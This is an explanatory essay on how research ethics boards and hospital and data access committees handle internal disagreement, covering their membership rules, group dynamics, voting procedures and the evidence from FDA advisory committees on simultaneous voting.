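# How Institutional Review Boards Handle Disagreement Among Their Own Members

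## The committees and what their members disagree about

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects in the United States before it starts. Its members read the protocol, the written plan of the study, and their decision binds the researchers. The United Kingdom and much of Europe have the same kind of body, called a research ethics committee (REC). A related body, the hospital ethics committee, advises on disputed treatment decisions but usually cannot impose its view. Another, the data access committee (DAC), decides who may use sensitive research data and for what purpose.

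Each committee has to reach a single decision, but its mix of members tends to make that hard. Committees include doctors, scientists, administrators and lay people because they notice different things. They also care about different things, and one member may accept a small chance of serious harm while another does not.

### Boards that review research

IRBs and RECs exist largely because of scandals. *Data Access Committees* (Cheah and Piasecki, 2020) traces research ethics to the experiments of Nazi doctors and to later American cases, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. In that study, the US Public Health Service enrolled African American men by deception and followed their untreated syphilis for about forty years, until a newspaper exposed the study in 1972 (Aulisio, 2016, *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*). Committee review took the final decision away from the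 investigator. According to Cheah and Piasecki, its purpose is to catch what a researcher with conflicting interests has overlooked or misjudged.

American boards work under the Common Rule, a set of regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other agencies adopted together in 1991 (AmeriCorps, 2022). HHS issued a revised version in January 2017 and may revise it again. In September, Gill (2026) reported in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that HHS had listed a planned rule but had not yet published its text.

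Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB needs at least five members. They must include at least one person who works mainly in science, one who works mainly outside it, and one who has no tie to the institution, personally or through close family. The same person can meet the last two requirements, so these minimums would allow a board of four staff scientists and one nonscientist from outside, although the rule also calls for varied backgrounds. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in its review except to answer the board's questions. Boards may invite experts, who cannot vote.

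A board can approve a protocol, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. In practice, boards also postpone decisions when they want a different proposal or more information. They call this deferral or tabling, and it is not on HHS's list of powers. Approval takes a majority of the members present, and the board can later suspend or end it. A board that disapproves a protocol must give the investigator its reasons in writing and a chance to respond. Under the version of the rule that AmeriCorps (2024) published, the agency may support research that needs IRB review only after the institution certifies that an IRB has approved it.

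Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), in force since 28 April 2026, an appointing authority in each UK nation selects committee members, who are unpaid volunteers and serve independently of their employers. A quorum is five members, including the chair and at least one lay member, someone with no professional involvement in research. The committee gives a favourable opinion, a favourable opinion with conditions, or an unfavourable opinion, and a study that needs review cannot start without a favourable one. If the full committee wants changes or answers first, it can issue a provisional opinion and leave the final one to its chair or a subcommittee.

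In principle, RECs also have less to disagree about than IRBs, because the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the study, assures them that experts have already reviewed the science. An IRB must satisfy itself that a study's procedures fit a sound research design. A member of an American board can therefore argue that a trial is too badly designed to prove anything, while a British member would mostly have to trust someone else's review.

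### Hospital ethics committees

Hospital committees grew out of treatment decisions that doctors could not make on medical grounds alone. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a physician at Swedish Hospital in Seattle, made long-term dialysis possible. The hospital opened 17 outpatient places but had far more candidates. Scribner appointed a surgeon and several lay people, including a minister, a housewife, a banker and a labor leader, to work out nonmedical grounds for choosing among them. Aulisio recounts that they considered age, sex, marital status, income, net worth and "future potential". A front-page article in the *New York Times* caused a furor, and the group became known as the "Seattle God Committee".

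In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state whose parents wanted her respirator withdrawn and whose doctors refused. The court sided with the parents and suggested that ethics committees might advise in such cases as an alternative to going to court. Disputes over severely impaired newborns added to the pressure for committees in the 1980s. In 1992 the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, began to require some mechanism for handling ethical issues, though not necessarily a committee. Its *Requirement for addressing ethical issues* specifies "a process" that staff, patients and families can use. According to Aulisio, about 1 percent of hospitals had a committee in the early 1980s, over 60 percent by the end of that decade and over 90 percent by the late 1990s.

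No national rule sets who must serve on these committees. In *Legal Briefing*, a survey of the law at the time, Pope (2011) found that New York required at least five members, including a physician, a nurse and someone with no governing, employment or contractual relationship with the hospital. Maryland required four members: a physician and a nurse not directly involved in the patient's care, a social worker, and the chief executive or a delegate. Colorado and Massachusetts did not specify how many members a committee needed or who they should be.

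In 1984 John Robertson distinguished between rules on whether a hospital must consult its committee and rules on whether it must follow the committee's advice. Pope found that both are optional for most American hospital committees. These committees may give advice, recommend a course of action, help the parties settle, or make no recommendation. A divided IRB must eventually reach a decision.

Several states had made exceptions. In New York nursing homes, a surrogate (the person who decides for a patient who cannot) could refuse life-sustaining treatment other than resuscitation only if the ethics committee or a court found that the decision met the legal standard. Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia and Tennessee let a committee act as the surrogate when no relative or close friend was available. Texas gave committees the most power. If the committee agreed with the doctor that a treatment was inappropriate,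 the hospital had to continue it for 10 days while trying to transfer the patient, and could then stop it even if the family objected. A split among the members matters much more there than where the doctor and family can ignore the committee's advice.

### Data access committees

Data access committees (DACs) are the newest of these bodies. Funders, regulators and journals increasingly expect researchers to share the individual health data behind their findings, with names removed. Publishing all the data openly is risky because data scientists have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous datasets, and even data that identify nobody can stigmatize an ethnic group or a district. A DAC lets the data holder share data case by case.

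Cheah and Piasecki found no widely accepted framework for how data access committees (DACs) should work, and some are quite informal. They propose drawing members from senior management, data management, ethics and the relevant research fields, and including some independent members to keep researchers from hoarding their data. A DAC can grant a request, refuse it, or grant it on conditions such as shared authorship or a signed agreement on use. A refusal has practical force because the committee acts for whoever holds the data, though Cheah and Piasecki would leave final authority with the institution.

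They also think a DAC should lean towards approving requests, provided that the new use has at least minimal social value and poses minimal risk, since reanalysing old data involves no contact with patients. Their evidence comes mainly from one research unit in Bangkok, whose DAC had reviewed just over 40 applications since January 2016. Some came from pharmaceutical companies that wanted data from trials in poor settings to register products in developed countries. Members could accept every factual statement in such a request and still disagree about whether the trial participants were getting a fair deal.

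### What a US board must find before it approves

The Common Rule has the most detailed test of the three. An IRB may approve a study only if it finds all of the following, put here in plain words:

1. The design is sound and exposes subjects to no unnecessary risk, and where appropriate the researchers rely on procedures that the subjects are undergoing anyway for their care.
2. The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to subjects, if any, and to the importance of the knowledge the study should produce.
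3. The selection of subjects is equitable.
4. The researchers will seek informed consent from each subject or a legal representative, as the rule requires.
5. They will document that consent, unless the board properly waives documentation.
6. Where appropriate, they will monitor the data to keep subjects safe.
7. Where appropriate, they will adequately protect privacy and confidentiality.
8. If some subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study includes extra safeguards for them.

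A board can treat the items on consent and its documentation almost as a checklist, but not the requirement that risks be reasonable. The subjects bear the possible harm, the benefit may go entirely to other people, and HHS gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Suppose a drug study offers healthy volunteers no medical benefit, and all the members accept that about one volunteer in 2,000 will have a serious reaction. Members who understand the rule correctly may still disagree about whether that risk is reasonable for the sake of a better drug.

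Members can also disagree about whether recruitment is "equitable." Researchers who recruit only at a public hospital may reach the patients who most need a treatment, but they may also put the risk on people with the fewest alternatives. Words like "adequate" and "appropriate" require similar but smaller judgments.

HHS says members should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A member who fears that a study of inherited aggression will encourage harsh laws has to leave that fear out when weighing the risks. The exclusion is lopsided, because the importance of the knowledge still counts in the study's favor.

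### Facts, meanings and values

Members can disagree about what is true, what a rule means, or how much weight competing values deserve. According to Pope, New Jersey's law on advance directives, the written instructions people leave for a time when they cannot make decisions, covers disputes of fact and disputes of meaning separately. Doctors and family may disagree about whether a patient has the capacity to decide, which is largely a question of fact that an examination can help answer. They may also disagree about how to read the directive. For example, a patient who refused "heroic measures" may or may not have meant to refuse a week of antibiotics.

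Scribner's committee in Seattle had a conflict of values. Doctors could establish who needed dialysis, but they had no medical basis for deciding whether a parent of three should go ahead of a younger person with no children.

These disputes call for different remedies. An expert or more data may settle a question of fact, and a lawyer, a precedent or a clearer draft may settle a question of meaning. A conflict of values may remain even after members agree on both. The hospital committee that the *Quinlan* court had in mind was, in Pope's description, closer to a "prognosis committee" of physicians. Physicians are the right people to ask whether a patient will wake up, but they have no special authority on whether a life without waking is worth prolonging, so hospital committees soon took in members from other disciplines.

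The sources of a dispute are often hard to separate at a real meeting. A member who objects that a $500 payment would unduly influence poor subjects may be predicting that they will ignore the risks, interpreting the phrase "undue influence", or expressing a conviction that nobody should pay poor people to take risks, whatever the amount. Evidence from earlier studies would test the prediction but wouldn't resolve the moral objection.

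The same kind of dispute arises in companies that build AI models. In a contested behavior decision, informed staff disagree about values when choosing what a model should do or how the company should respond to the way people use it.

### Disagreement within a board and inconsistency between boards

Disagreement within a board occurs when its members split over a case. Inconsistency between boards occurs when they reach different decisions, or make different demands, on the same case. Either can occur without the other. Suppose two five-member boards review the same protocol. If each approves it by three votes to two, both boards are divided, but the researcher gets the same answer from both. If one board approves it unanimously and the other rejects it unanimously, the researcher gets opposite answers even though no member dissented.

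A unanimous vote shows only that those members agree. They may work for the same institution, have learned the job from the same chair and remember the same lawsuit. A board that set a limit on payments to subjects years ago may no longer think of the limit as a choice. More discussion among the same members is unlikely to reveal that it is one, because none of them disputes the limit.

The written criteria can also differ slightly, because each federal agency keeps its own copy of the Common Rule. The Justice Department's copy as of July 2026, eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, names pregnant women among the vulnerable groups that need extra safeguards, but the corresponding passage in the HHS text does not.

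Inconsistency becomes visible when several boards review the same study. Cheah and Piasecki say it is one cause of the growing cost and paperwork that led regulators to introduce central review for multi-site studies. The UK sends each study to no more than one REC, apart from appeals and cases where the law requires more. This spares applicants contradictory answers, but it also means nobody learns what another REC would have decided. UK policy addresses the underlying differences through common training and encourages members to sit in on other committees' meetings. Members are also expected to bring their own ethical judgement to each review, which limits how far training can reduce their differences.

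In Singapore, Pope reports, once one hospital committee refused to authorize an organ donation by a living person, its decision bound all the other committees. The donor could not try another hospital, so a single strict committee could block a donation that every other committee in the country would have approved.

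## Discussion before the vote

Boards that start a meeting divided usually end it with a unanimous vote. The sociologist Laura Stark watched three IRBs for a year, and an Inside Higher Ed interviewer noted in 2012 that the most jarring dissent she had observed was an abstention.

Members may vote the same way because they have convinced one another, because junior members don't want to contradict senior ones, or because most of them have not read the protocol closely. A 10–0 count is compatible with any of these explanations, so telling them apart requires evidence from the discussion and from what members say privately.

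### The steps of a meeting

Federal rules do not dictate how a board discusses a protocol, so boards develop their own routines. Einstein IRB's *What To Expect at an IRB Meeting* gives the usual order for a new study at one New York medical school:

1. A primary reviewer briefly summarizes the study and presents all the major problems.
2. A secondary reviewer covers the consent form, without repeating earlier points.
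3. Members discuss the controversial issues one by one.
4. A statistician comments.
5. The chair states or confirms the findings that the regulations require.
6. The chair ends the discussion and calls for a vote on a motion, such as approving or disapproving the study.

Researchers may join the discussion of their own study but must leave before the vote. Minor changes to the consent form go to a staff analyst and take up no meeting time.

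Some of the discussion happens before the meeting. In *From anonymity to "open doors"*, the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman (2012) reports an interview with a board director who expects reviewers to contact researchers in advance, either under their own names or through staff. The director removed 12 long-serving members, most of whom did not want to do this. An early exchange can clear up a missing dose or an ambiguous sentence before anyone argues about it.

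Boards differ in how much they expect members to read before a meeting. Brigham Young University expects everyone at the meeting to have read and made notes on every study, according to its *IRB Member Review Responsibilities and Guidance*. At Mid Michigan College, the assigned reviewers receive the complete file and lead the discussion, while the others review only summary information. A member who has seen only a summary has little basis to dispute the assigned reviewers' account of the risks.

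The chair also has a lot of influence. At Einstein, the chair decides when members have raised all the important issues. A chair who moves on quickly may never hear from someone who was still working out how to word an objection.

### What persuaded members in Stark's study

Stark's research is the closest look at how boards move from disagreement to agreement. Six boards turned her down when she first asked to observe and record their meetings for a year. She then interviewed a national sample of IRB chairs and asked some who had seemed eager to help, and three boards agreed. She attended their full-board meetings, recorded most of them with consent, and interviewed most of the members.

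Members typically arrived with serious disagreements about protocols, Stark (2012) writes in *The Curious Case of IRB Voting*, but they settled them quickly and politely. Her explanation centers on what she calls "warrants", the reasons people give for holding an opinion. Board members used three kinds:

- **Matters of fact:** a member might point to a recent article that reported similar failure rates.
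- **Personal experience:** a member might say that their father would not understand the consent form.
- **Professional experience:** a member might say that participants in their own research had responded differently.

Members judged whose warrant was best and then came round to that person's opinion. Professional experience tended to persuade them most.

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2011), Stark describes this discussion as a process of deciding who had the most persuasive claim to knowledge about the matter. That works well when the dispute is about facts. If a cardiologist has performed a procedure 500 times, the other members have good reason to accept that doctor's estimate of how often it causes bleeding.

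But all three of Stark's examples concern what has happened or is likely to happen. Even the remark about the father is a prediction, which the board could test by giving the form to a few people like him. None of the examples is about how much bleeding is acceptable for the sake of a better treatment. A board that has just accepted the cardiologist's estimate may also accept the cardiologist's view on that question, without noticing that it is a different kind of question.

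Members also judged the researchers. One applicant annoyed a board member by misspelling "principal." Stark explains that members took such errors as signs of carelessness and worried that a careless researcher might give someone the wrong dose. When members argue about a protocol's risks, they can therefore be arguing partly about whether to trust the person running it.

The three boards were not a random sample. Stark concluded from her interviews with chairs that these boards were unusually open to being studied. Boards with a domineering chair or frightened members may have been less likely to let her in.

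### How past decisions become precedents

Stark also found that boards reason from their own earlier cases. When a new protocol resembles an old one, members recall what worried them before and what they did about it. She calls these earlier decisions "local precedents" and compares the practice to English common law, in which past rulings strongly influence new ones.

Boards draw on experts' warrants when they devise a remedy for a new problem, and that remedy can then serve as a precedent. Suppose a psychiatrist once persuaded a board to require a follow-up phone call after interviews about trauma. When the next trauma study arrives, members may ask for the same call without repeating the argument. They can agree within a minute because the board was persuaded years earlier, though newer members may never have heard the argument.

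At a federal webinar summarized in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), Stark said that turnover among members and staff can either refresh a board's precedents or entrench them. She also argued that a board may be consistent with its own history even when it disagrees with another board about the same protocol.

Boards rely on people's memories for much of what they know about their past decisions. In *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022), Holly Fernandez Lynch, who co-chairs a consortium that studies research oversight, says boards rarely have a formal way to review earlier decisions. Her group tried several methods of summarizing past decisions about comparative effectiveness research, which compares existing treatments. The group wanted summaries that were valid, comprehensive, searchable and efficient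 to produce, but no method met all four criteria. The group concluded that boards would need to write the summaries while reviewing each protocol.

If a board doesn't record its reasons, a newer member who doubts a precedent has little to check, and the longest-serving member may be the only one who remembers the case. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, recommends that boards monitor their decisions for consistency and clearly explain any departure from earlier ones. He adds that inappropriate consistency is as troubling as arbitrary inconsistency, so a board must also be able to discover that an old decision was wrong.

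### Who speaks and who stays silent

Charles Lidz, Philip Candilis, Paul Appelbaum and colleagues recorded meetings at large American medical centers and quantified what Stark had mostly described. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues observed 20 meetings at 10 leading centers between November 2006 and July 2009, transcribed the discussions, and compared them with the Common Rule's criteria for approval.

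Lidz and colleagues found that boards discussed informed consent in 102 of 104 reviews and asked questions or requested changes about it in 92. Boards were less thorough about risk. *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* reports that boards discussed how to minimize risk in 65 of the 82 reviews where the issue was relevant. In two cases they raised it and left it unresolved. Lidz was impressed by how thoughtful the discussions were but said that "they just sometimes don't cover everything."

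A board can approve a study unanimously even if nobody discussed a particular question about it. Recordings of the meetings don't show whether members considered the question while reading and found nothing wrong, or assumed that someone else had checked.

The emphasis on consent may also make agreement easier. Any member can read a consent form and suggest a clearer sentence, and the others can usually accept the change without giving up much. Compromise is harder when one member thinks the study is too dangerous to run.

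In *The Silent Majority*, the same team (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) examined who spoke in board meetings, using data from eight of the 25 medical centers that received the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Primary reviewers and chairs contributed substantially to the discussion of protocols, while other members contributed little. The rules require only five members, but some surveys put the average board at 15 or more. On a board of that size, a unanimous vote may mostly reflect the judgment of three or four people.

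Candilis and colleagues inferred that smaller boards might do the work equally well. They argue that if members without an assigned role rarely speak, it is hard to claim that they matter much to the deliberations. That doesn't quite follow, because a member who speaks twice a year may prevent a serious mistake on one of those occasions, and a primary reviewer may prepare more carefully knowing that others will be listening. The quiet members might also say more if the chair asked for their views.

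The team also studied community members, who have no tie to the institution, and found another reason for caution. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members seldom served as primary reviewers and were hesitant about the role, and they were less active than others as secondary reviewers. But when they had no assigned role, they played a much larger part in the discussion than other unassigned members, and they concentrated on what the consent form disclosed. A board that cut its unassigned members to save time could lose some of the people most likely to speak up.

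### Pressure from colleagues

The recordings show that many members say little but don't show why, though Klitzman's interviews suggest some reasons. Between 2007 and 2009 he contacted 60 institutions and interviewed 46 people from 34 of them. Thirty-nine were chairs, directors or administrators and seven were other members, so he heard mostly from the people who run boards.

Many board members review the work of people they see every day. In *Members of the Same Club* (2011), Klitzman quotes a co-chair who said that when one researcher came to explain his study, "it was like a *locker room*." She wondered whether friendships affected the board's ability to protect subjects. At another institution, a resident (a doctor still in training) reviewed senior faculty members' protocols and told them what was wrong. The board told him he could withdraw from such reviews because his department might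 not like him "rattling cages", but he continued to do them.

Another new reviewer, a scientist, was appalled by a colleague's protocol but would not go to the colleague outside the meeting to suggest changes. The person who told Klitzman about it said the board "just kind of limped along". Many boards keep reviewers' names from researchers to avoid this sort of friction.

Anonymity also makes it easier for members to be harsh. One of Klitzman's interviewees said that members were blunter about researchers they had never met and softened their remarks after meeting them, even if the decision was the same. In *Behind Closed Doors, Part 2*, a review of Stark's book, board member Hunt sees an advantage in this because members can propose tougher demands when researchers cannot hold them individually responsible. Members are still not anonymous to senior colleagues on the board.

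Nonscientists face a different kind of pressure. A longtime administrator told Klitzman, "Sometimes I think my questions are stupid." She did not feel that the scientists looked down on her, but she was sometimes intimidated. In *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), Klitzman also cites a survey of 32 nonscientific and unaffiliated members from 11 boards, in which 88 percent said they had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. The figure does not measure how often these members dropped an objection as a result.

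Members sometimes face open pressure to stay quiet. *IRBs may be less effective if policies fail to address psychological dynamics* describes a member who was verbally bullied after raising a conflict of interest. The chair stayed silent, and the incident discouraged further discussion. If a chair allows this even once, members may keep later objections to themselves.

Board members with ties to the research under review do not always persuade their colleagues. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a member who belonged to a research group whose protocols the board reviewed. He tried to defend the protocols, but the board was tough on them and "the discussion didn't go his way." The interviewee still thought the member's explanations had helped, because the research had seemed "a little crazy" on its face.

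### Persuasion or deference

Stark told Inside Higher Ed that members arrive with disagreements and "leave with genuine consensus". She has better grounds for this view than most people because she heard the arguments and interviewed most of the members. A board leader quoted in *IRB members in their own words* likewise said that members usually reach a "pretty easy consensus", although some cases provoke strong opinions on either side.

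Unanimous votes are weak support for her view, however, because members who were merely going along would produce them too. According to *The Science of Meetings* (2022), by WCG, a company that runs commercial review boards, members tend to vote for approval when an influential member speaks first and forcefully for it, even if a majority had planned to disapprove. Some admit after the meeting that they had not wanted to vote as they did. Lower-status members also hold back information that the group needs.

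WCG cites experiments in which researchers polled group members before a meeting, varied who presented first and compared the outcomes. These experiments give good reason to expect that presentation order influences IRB decisions, but they do not show how often it decides a vote. WCG's remarks about its own field are closer to professional testimony than to measurement.

Both probably happen, sometimes in the same meeting. Deference can be sensible, as when a lay member accepts a pharmacologist's word on a drug interaction. It becomes a problem when the member also defers on a question of values.

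A chair or auditor could look for the difference by asking members to write down their provisional view and main reason before the discussion, and again privately after the vote. The table lists the results to expect under each explanation.

| What to check | If members were persuaded | If members deferred to status |
|---|---|---|
| Private view after the vote | It matches the vote | It still matches what they wrote beforehand |
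| Reason for changing position | They can give the argument or fact that moved them | They name a person but cannot say what was convincing |
| Who prevails | It varies with the subject | The same senior members prevail, even outside their fields |
| A different first speaker in similar cases | The outcome usually stays the same | The outcome tends to follow the most senior speaker |

No single check is decisive, because people can invent a reason after the fact, and a member may sincerely change their mind because a respected colleague spoke first. But if half of a board's members privately opposed a study they had all just voted to approve, it would be hard to call the result a consensus.

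Rosenfeld notes that a few members often dominate discussion because of their authority, expertise or personality, but that a short discussion may simply mean the protocol was routine. He suggests reviewing recordings or minutes to see who regularly doesn't speak, and surveying members about whether they feel heard. An auditor could then compare discussions of routine and difficult protocols, because if the same members stay quiet in both, routine business doesn't explain their silence.

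Minutes alone are a poor guide to a board's discussion. Stark compared the official records of two reviews with the reviews themselves and found that the records presented each board as a single actor. Rosenfeld adds that worries about privacy and liability encourage boards to write as little as possible. Outside observers can see more, and a review network founded by the University of California and Stanford sends peers to watch meetings. Its representative at the federal webinar acknowledged that a visit shows only how a board works at one point in time.

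Many boards will not let researchers watch their discussions. For *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs* (2020), Klitzman, Appelbaum and colleagues approached 49 boards that review studies for several institutions. Twenty agreed to take part, and only half of those allowed both interviews and observation. The four largest commercial boards declined to take part.

A chair can run a better discussion without a researcher in the room. PRIMR, an American association for research ethics professionals, warns in *Risk of groupthink* about discussions where someone asks whether everyone agrees, pauses briefly and moves on. The chair could instead ask a quiet member what would have to change for them to vote the other way. Similarly, doctors on one of Klitzman's boards admit that they cannot read a consent form as a layperson would, so they ask the lay members what they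 think.

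## Voting rules and the recording of dissent

Most boards vote when discussion leaves them divided, despite objections to settling moral questions that way. The result of a split vote can depend on how the board treats abstentions, conflicts of interest and the chair's vote, so two boards with the same division of opinion could reach different decisions on the same study.

### What counts as a majority

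*Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017) explains the voting rules for IRBs. It was written by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees IRBs. A board can vote only if it has a quorum, which is more than half of all its members, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. Approval requires a majority of the members present.

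On a board of 11, six members make a quorum and four of those six can approve a study, so just over a third of the board can decide for all of it. A board may set a higher quorum to avoid this.

Approval requires a majority of the members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If 10 members are present and five vote for a study, three vote against and two abstain, the motion to approve fails because it needs six votes. The board has not disapproved the study, however, and can vote on another motion, such as one to require changes or defer the decision.

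Unlike abstainers, members who recuse themselves because of a conflicting interest do not count towards the quorum. If the two abstainers had recused themselves, five votes out of the remaining eight would have been enough. FDA guidance forbids recording a recusal as an abstention, a mistake that can make an approved study look like a failed one. Recusal can also prevent a vote. If six members of an 11-member board are present and one withdraws, only five are left and the board loses its quorum. The same happens if the only nonscientist leaves the room.

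Members can vote by phone or video if they received the study documents beforehand. Absent members may send comments for the others to consider, but they may not vote by email or send a colleague to vote for them.

British committees are supposed to try harder to agree before they vote. The UK Health Departments' Research Ethics Service's *Standard Operating Procedures for Research Ethics Committees* (version 7.7, 2025) tells committees to reach unanimous decisions by consensus wherever possible. If they cannot, they vote by a show of hands, and a simple majority of the members present and entitled to vote decides. Read literally, this means an abstention counts against a study in Britain too.

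Version 7.7 set the quorum at seven, including the chair or a deputy, a lay member and an expert member, so four votes could carry a decision. If a US health agency was funding the study, the committee instead needed a majority of its whole membership, or eight people on a committee of 15. Version 8, new clinical trial regulations and the present quorum of five all took effect on 28 April 2026. Three votes can now form a majority, although the Health Research Authority, which runs the committees in England, still intends to have at least seven members at each full meeting. According to the authority's *HRA Latest*, version 8.1 has since replaced version 8 to clarify which committees can review certain studies in Northern Ireland.

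Australia relies less on counting votes. Under its National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research, committees should try to decide by general agreement, which need not be unanimous. A committee therefore does not have to treat a 5–4 split as settling the matter, but someone, usually the chair, has to judge whether there is still general agreement when two of nine members are unhappy.

### Ties and the chair's vote

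In an American IRB, a tied vote does not approve a study, because half of the members present is not a majority. The study cannot start, which protects the subjects but may delay a useful treatment. Other systems let the chair break the tie.

The British chair could give a casting vote under version 7.7, but first had to consider other ways of reaching a more consensual decision, such as consulting a referee (an outside adviser without a vote) on the point that divided the committee.

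Danish chairs have more power. Under the *Danish Act on Clinical Trials of Medicinal Products*, as passed in 2016, a committee that cannot agree decides by majority vote, and the chair's vote settles a tie. In cases about authorizing a trial, the chair must also be part of the majority. If seven of the eight members want to authorize a trial and the chair does not, the committee cannot authorize it, but the chair cannot refuse it alone because one member is not a majority. The act's voting rules do not resolve this deadlock, but they let the chair decide alone when a legal deadline requires it, so a long enough stalemate might end with the chair's view prevailing.

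The Danish committee has four lay members and four members, including the chair, who must be active in health research. Under this rule, if the committee splits evenly between the two groups, the researchers win an ordinary vote. In a vote on authorizing a trial, the laypeople cannot win by persuading just one researcher unless that researcher is the chair.

Ties seem to be uncommon on comparable bodies. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 meetings of panels that advise the FDA on whether to approve devices. There was one tie, a 3–3 split in October 2013. The chair, who votes on these panels only to break ties, voted for approval.

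### Voting on each criterion or on the whole study

A board can vote once on whether to approve a study, or it can vote on each approval criterion and work out the result from those votes. The two methods can produce opposite results even if no member changes their mind.

Suppose the nine members of a board disagree about whether a study meets three of the Common Rule's criteria, but all agree that it meets the rest. Three members think the study fails the first disputed criterion, another three think it fails the second, and the remaining three think it fails the third.

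| Members | Are the risks reasonable? | Is the selection of subjects equitable? | Is the consent process adequate? | Can the board approve the study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7, 8 and 9 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Result** | **Yes, 6–3** | **Yes, 6–3** | **Yes, 6–3** | **No, 9–0** |

A study must meet every criterion, so if three members each find a different one of three criteria unmet, all three have to vote against the study. If they vote on each criterion separately, however, every criterion passes 2–1 and the study appears to qualify. The full Common Rule list has eight criteria, so eight members could each find a different one unmet. Every criterion would then pass 7–1, even though no member considered the study approvable.

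Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, then showed how general it is and founded the formal study of judgment aggregation. The paper considered groups that vote on logically connected statements, such as "the risks are reasonable", "consent is adequate" and "both are true". It proved that no method can accept any consistent set of opinions from the members, count all members equally, treat all the statements by the same rule, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of opinions.

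A better ballot therefore won't solve the problem, so a board has to decide what to give up. A board that votes only on the outcome has no official view on the separate criteria, while one that votes only on the criteria may approve a study that all its members would reject.

US regulators leave the choice partly open. FDA guidance says that a board must find every criterion satisfied and that its written procedures should cover how it considers them, but approval takes a majority vote. Some meetings combine the two steps, as at Einstein, where the chair confirms the findings before the vote. In the nine-member example, a chair who asked about each criterion would get six yes answers each time and could honestly announce that the study had met them all, and the members would then have to vote against that finding.

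Voting on the outcome is safer for the subjects, but it makes the decision hard to explain. In the example, the board would have to list three faults in its written reasons to the investigator, though two-thirds of its members would disagree with each one.

The investigator can also win approval without resolving every objection. If she fixes the consent process, members 7, 8 and 9 will vote for the study, and the vote becomes 3–6. If she then fixes the recruitment plan, the study passes 6–3, although three members still think the risks are unreasonable. Fixing the risks instead of the recruitment plan would give the same result. A board can anticipate this by taking an informal count on each criterion before holding a binding vote on the whole study.

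Real voters do not always reason as strictly as the nine members do. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues identified 136 votes by device-panel members who were confident that a device was safe or that it was effective, but not both. Of these votes, 76 were against approval, 17 were abstentions, and 43 were in favor. In 29 of the 43, the member was confident about safety but not effectiveness, and may have considered uncertain effectiveness the less serious problem.

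Device panels only advise, so their members can weigh one shortcoming against other considerations. IRB members may not trade one criterion against another, but no one could tell from a single vote on the outcome that a member had done so.

### Voting in turn or at the same time

The best evidence on how voting procedures affect expert committees comes from the FDA's advisory committees, in which outside doctors, statisticians, patient representatives and others advise the agency on difficult drug and device applications. Members used to vote aloud in turn, each explaining their vote. On August 1, 2007, the FDA switched to simultaneous voting. Members now press electronic buttons, and they reveal and explain their own votes only after the chair has announced the totals.

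In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou studied the change using transcripts and minutes from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, in which committees voted on 1,091 questions. Nearly 45 percent of the votes were unanimous before the switch, compared with about 26 percent afterwards. When Chan and Markou adjusted for differences in the products, questions and committee membership, the estimated drop was smaller, from 44.5 to 32.1 percent.

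The FDA had switched to simultaneous voting because it worried about herding, in which later voters follow earlier ones. Chan and Markou think much of the switch's effect came before the vote. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan explains that people who expect to hear everyone's reasons during the vote have less motive to argue beforehand. Under simultaneous voting, a member who stays passive in the discussion may have to vote without knowing what the others think.

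The transcripts fit this account. After the switch, members addressed more of their questions to one another by name (9.9 percent of questions in a meeting, up from 8 percent) and shared the speaking time more evenly. Their discussions also covered a wider range of topics. Chan and Markou measured this with software that represents each word as a point in space, with words of similar meaning close together. They judged a discussion to be more diverse when the words in its transcript were more widely scattered. The measure can detect a wider range of topics but not whether the extra topics were worth the committee's time.

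The broader discussion is estimated to account for about half of the fall in unanimous votes. The remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was almost as large as the effect of discussion, so herding could still explain much of the change.

They also looked at whether the committees gave better advice after the switch to simultaneous voting. Manufacturers or the FDA later withdrew or discontinued, for reasons of safety or effectiveness, 6 of the 70 drugs that were recommended by a committee and approved by the FDA in the period of voting in turn, and 5 of 145 from the later period. The committees recommended 72 percent of the drugs they reviewed after the switch and 67 percent before it, so greater caution does not explain the difference. Chan describes decisions by simultaneous vote as "more than twice as effective." Eleven cases are too few to support a claim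 that strong, and the older drugs had been on the market longer, which gave their problems more time to appear.

The numbers for boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent notice of serious risk, are larger. Of the drugs approved without one, 14 of 43 later received one in the earlier period, compared with 6 of 68 in the later period. But the FDA also put these warnings on a larger share of drugs at approval after the switch, 77 of 145 compared with 27 of 70 before it. Better committee discussions may have revealed the risks sooner, or the agency may have become quicker to warn for other reasons. Every committee switched on the same day, so there is no control group to separate these explanations.

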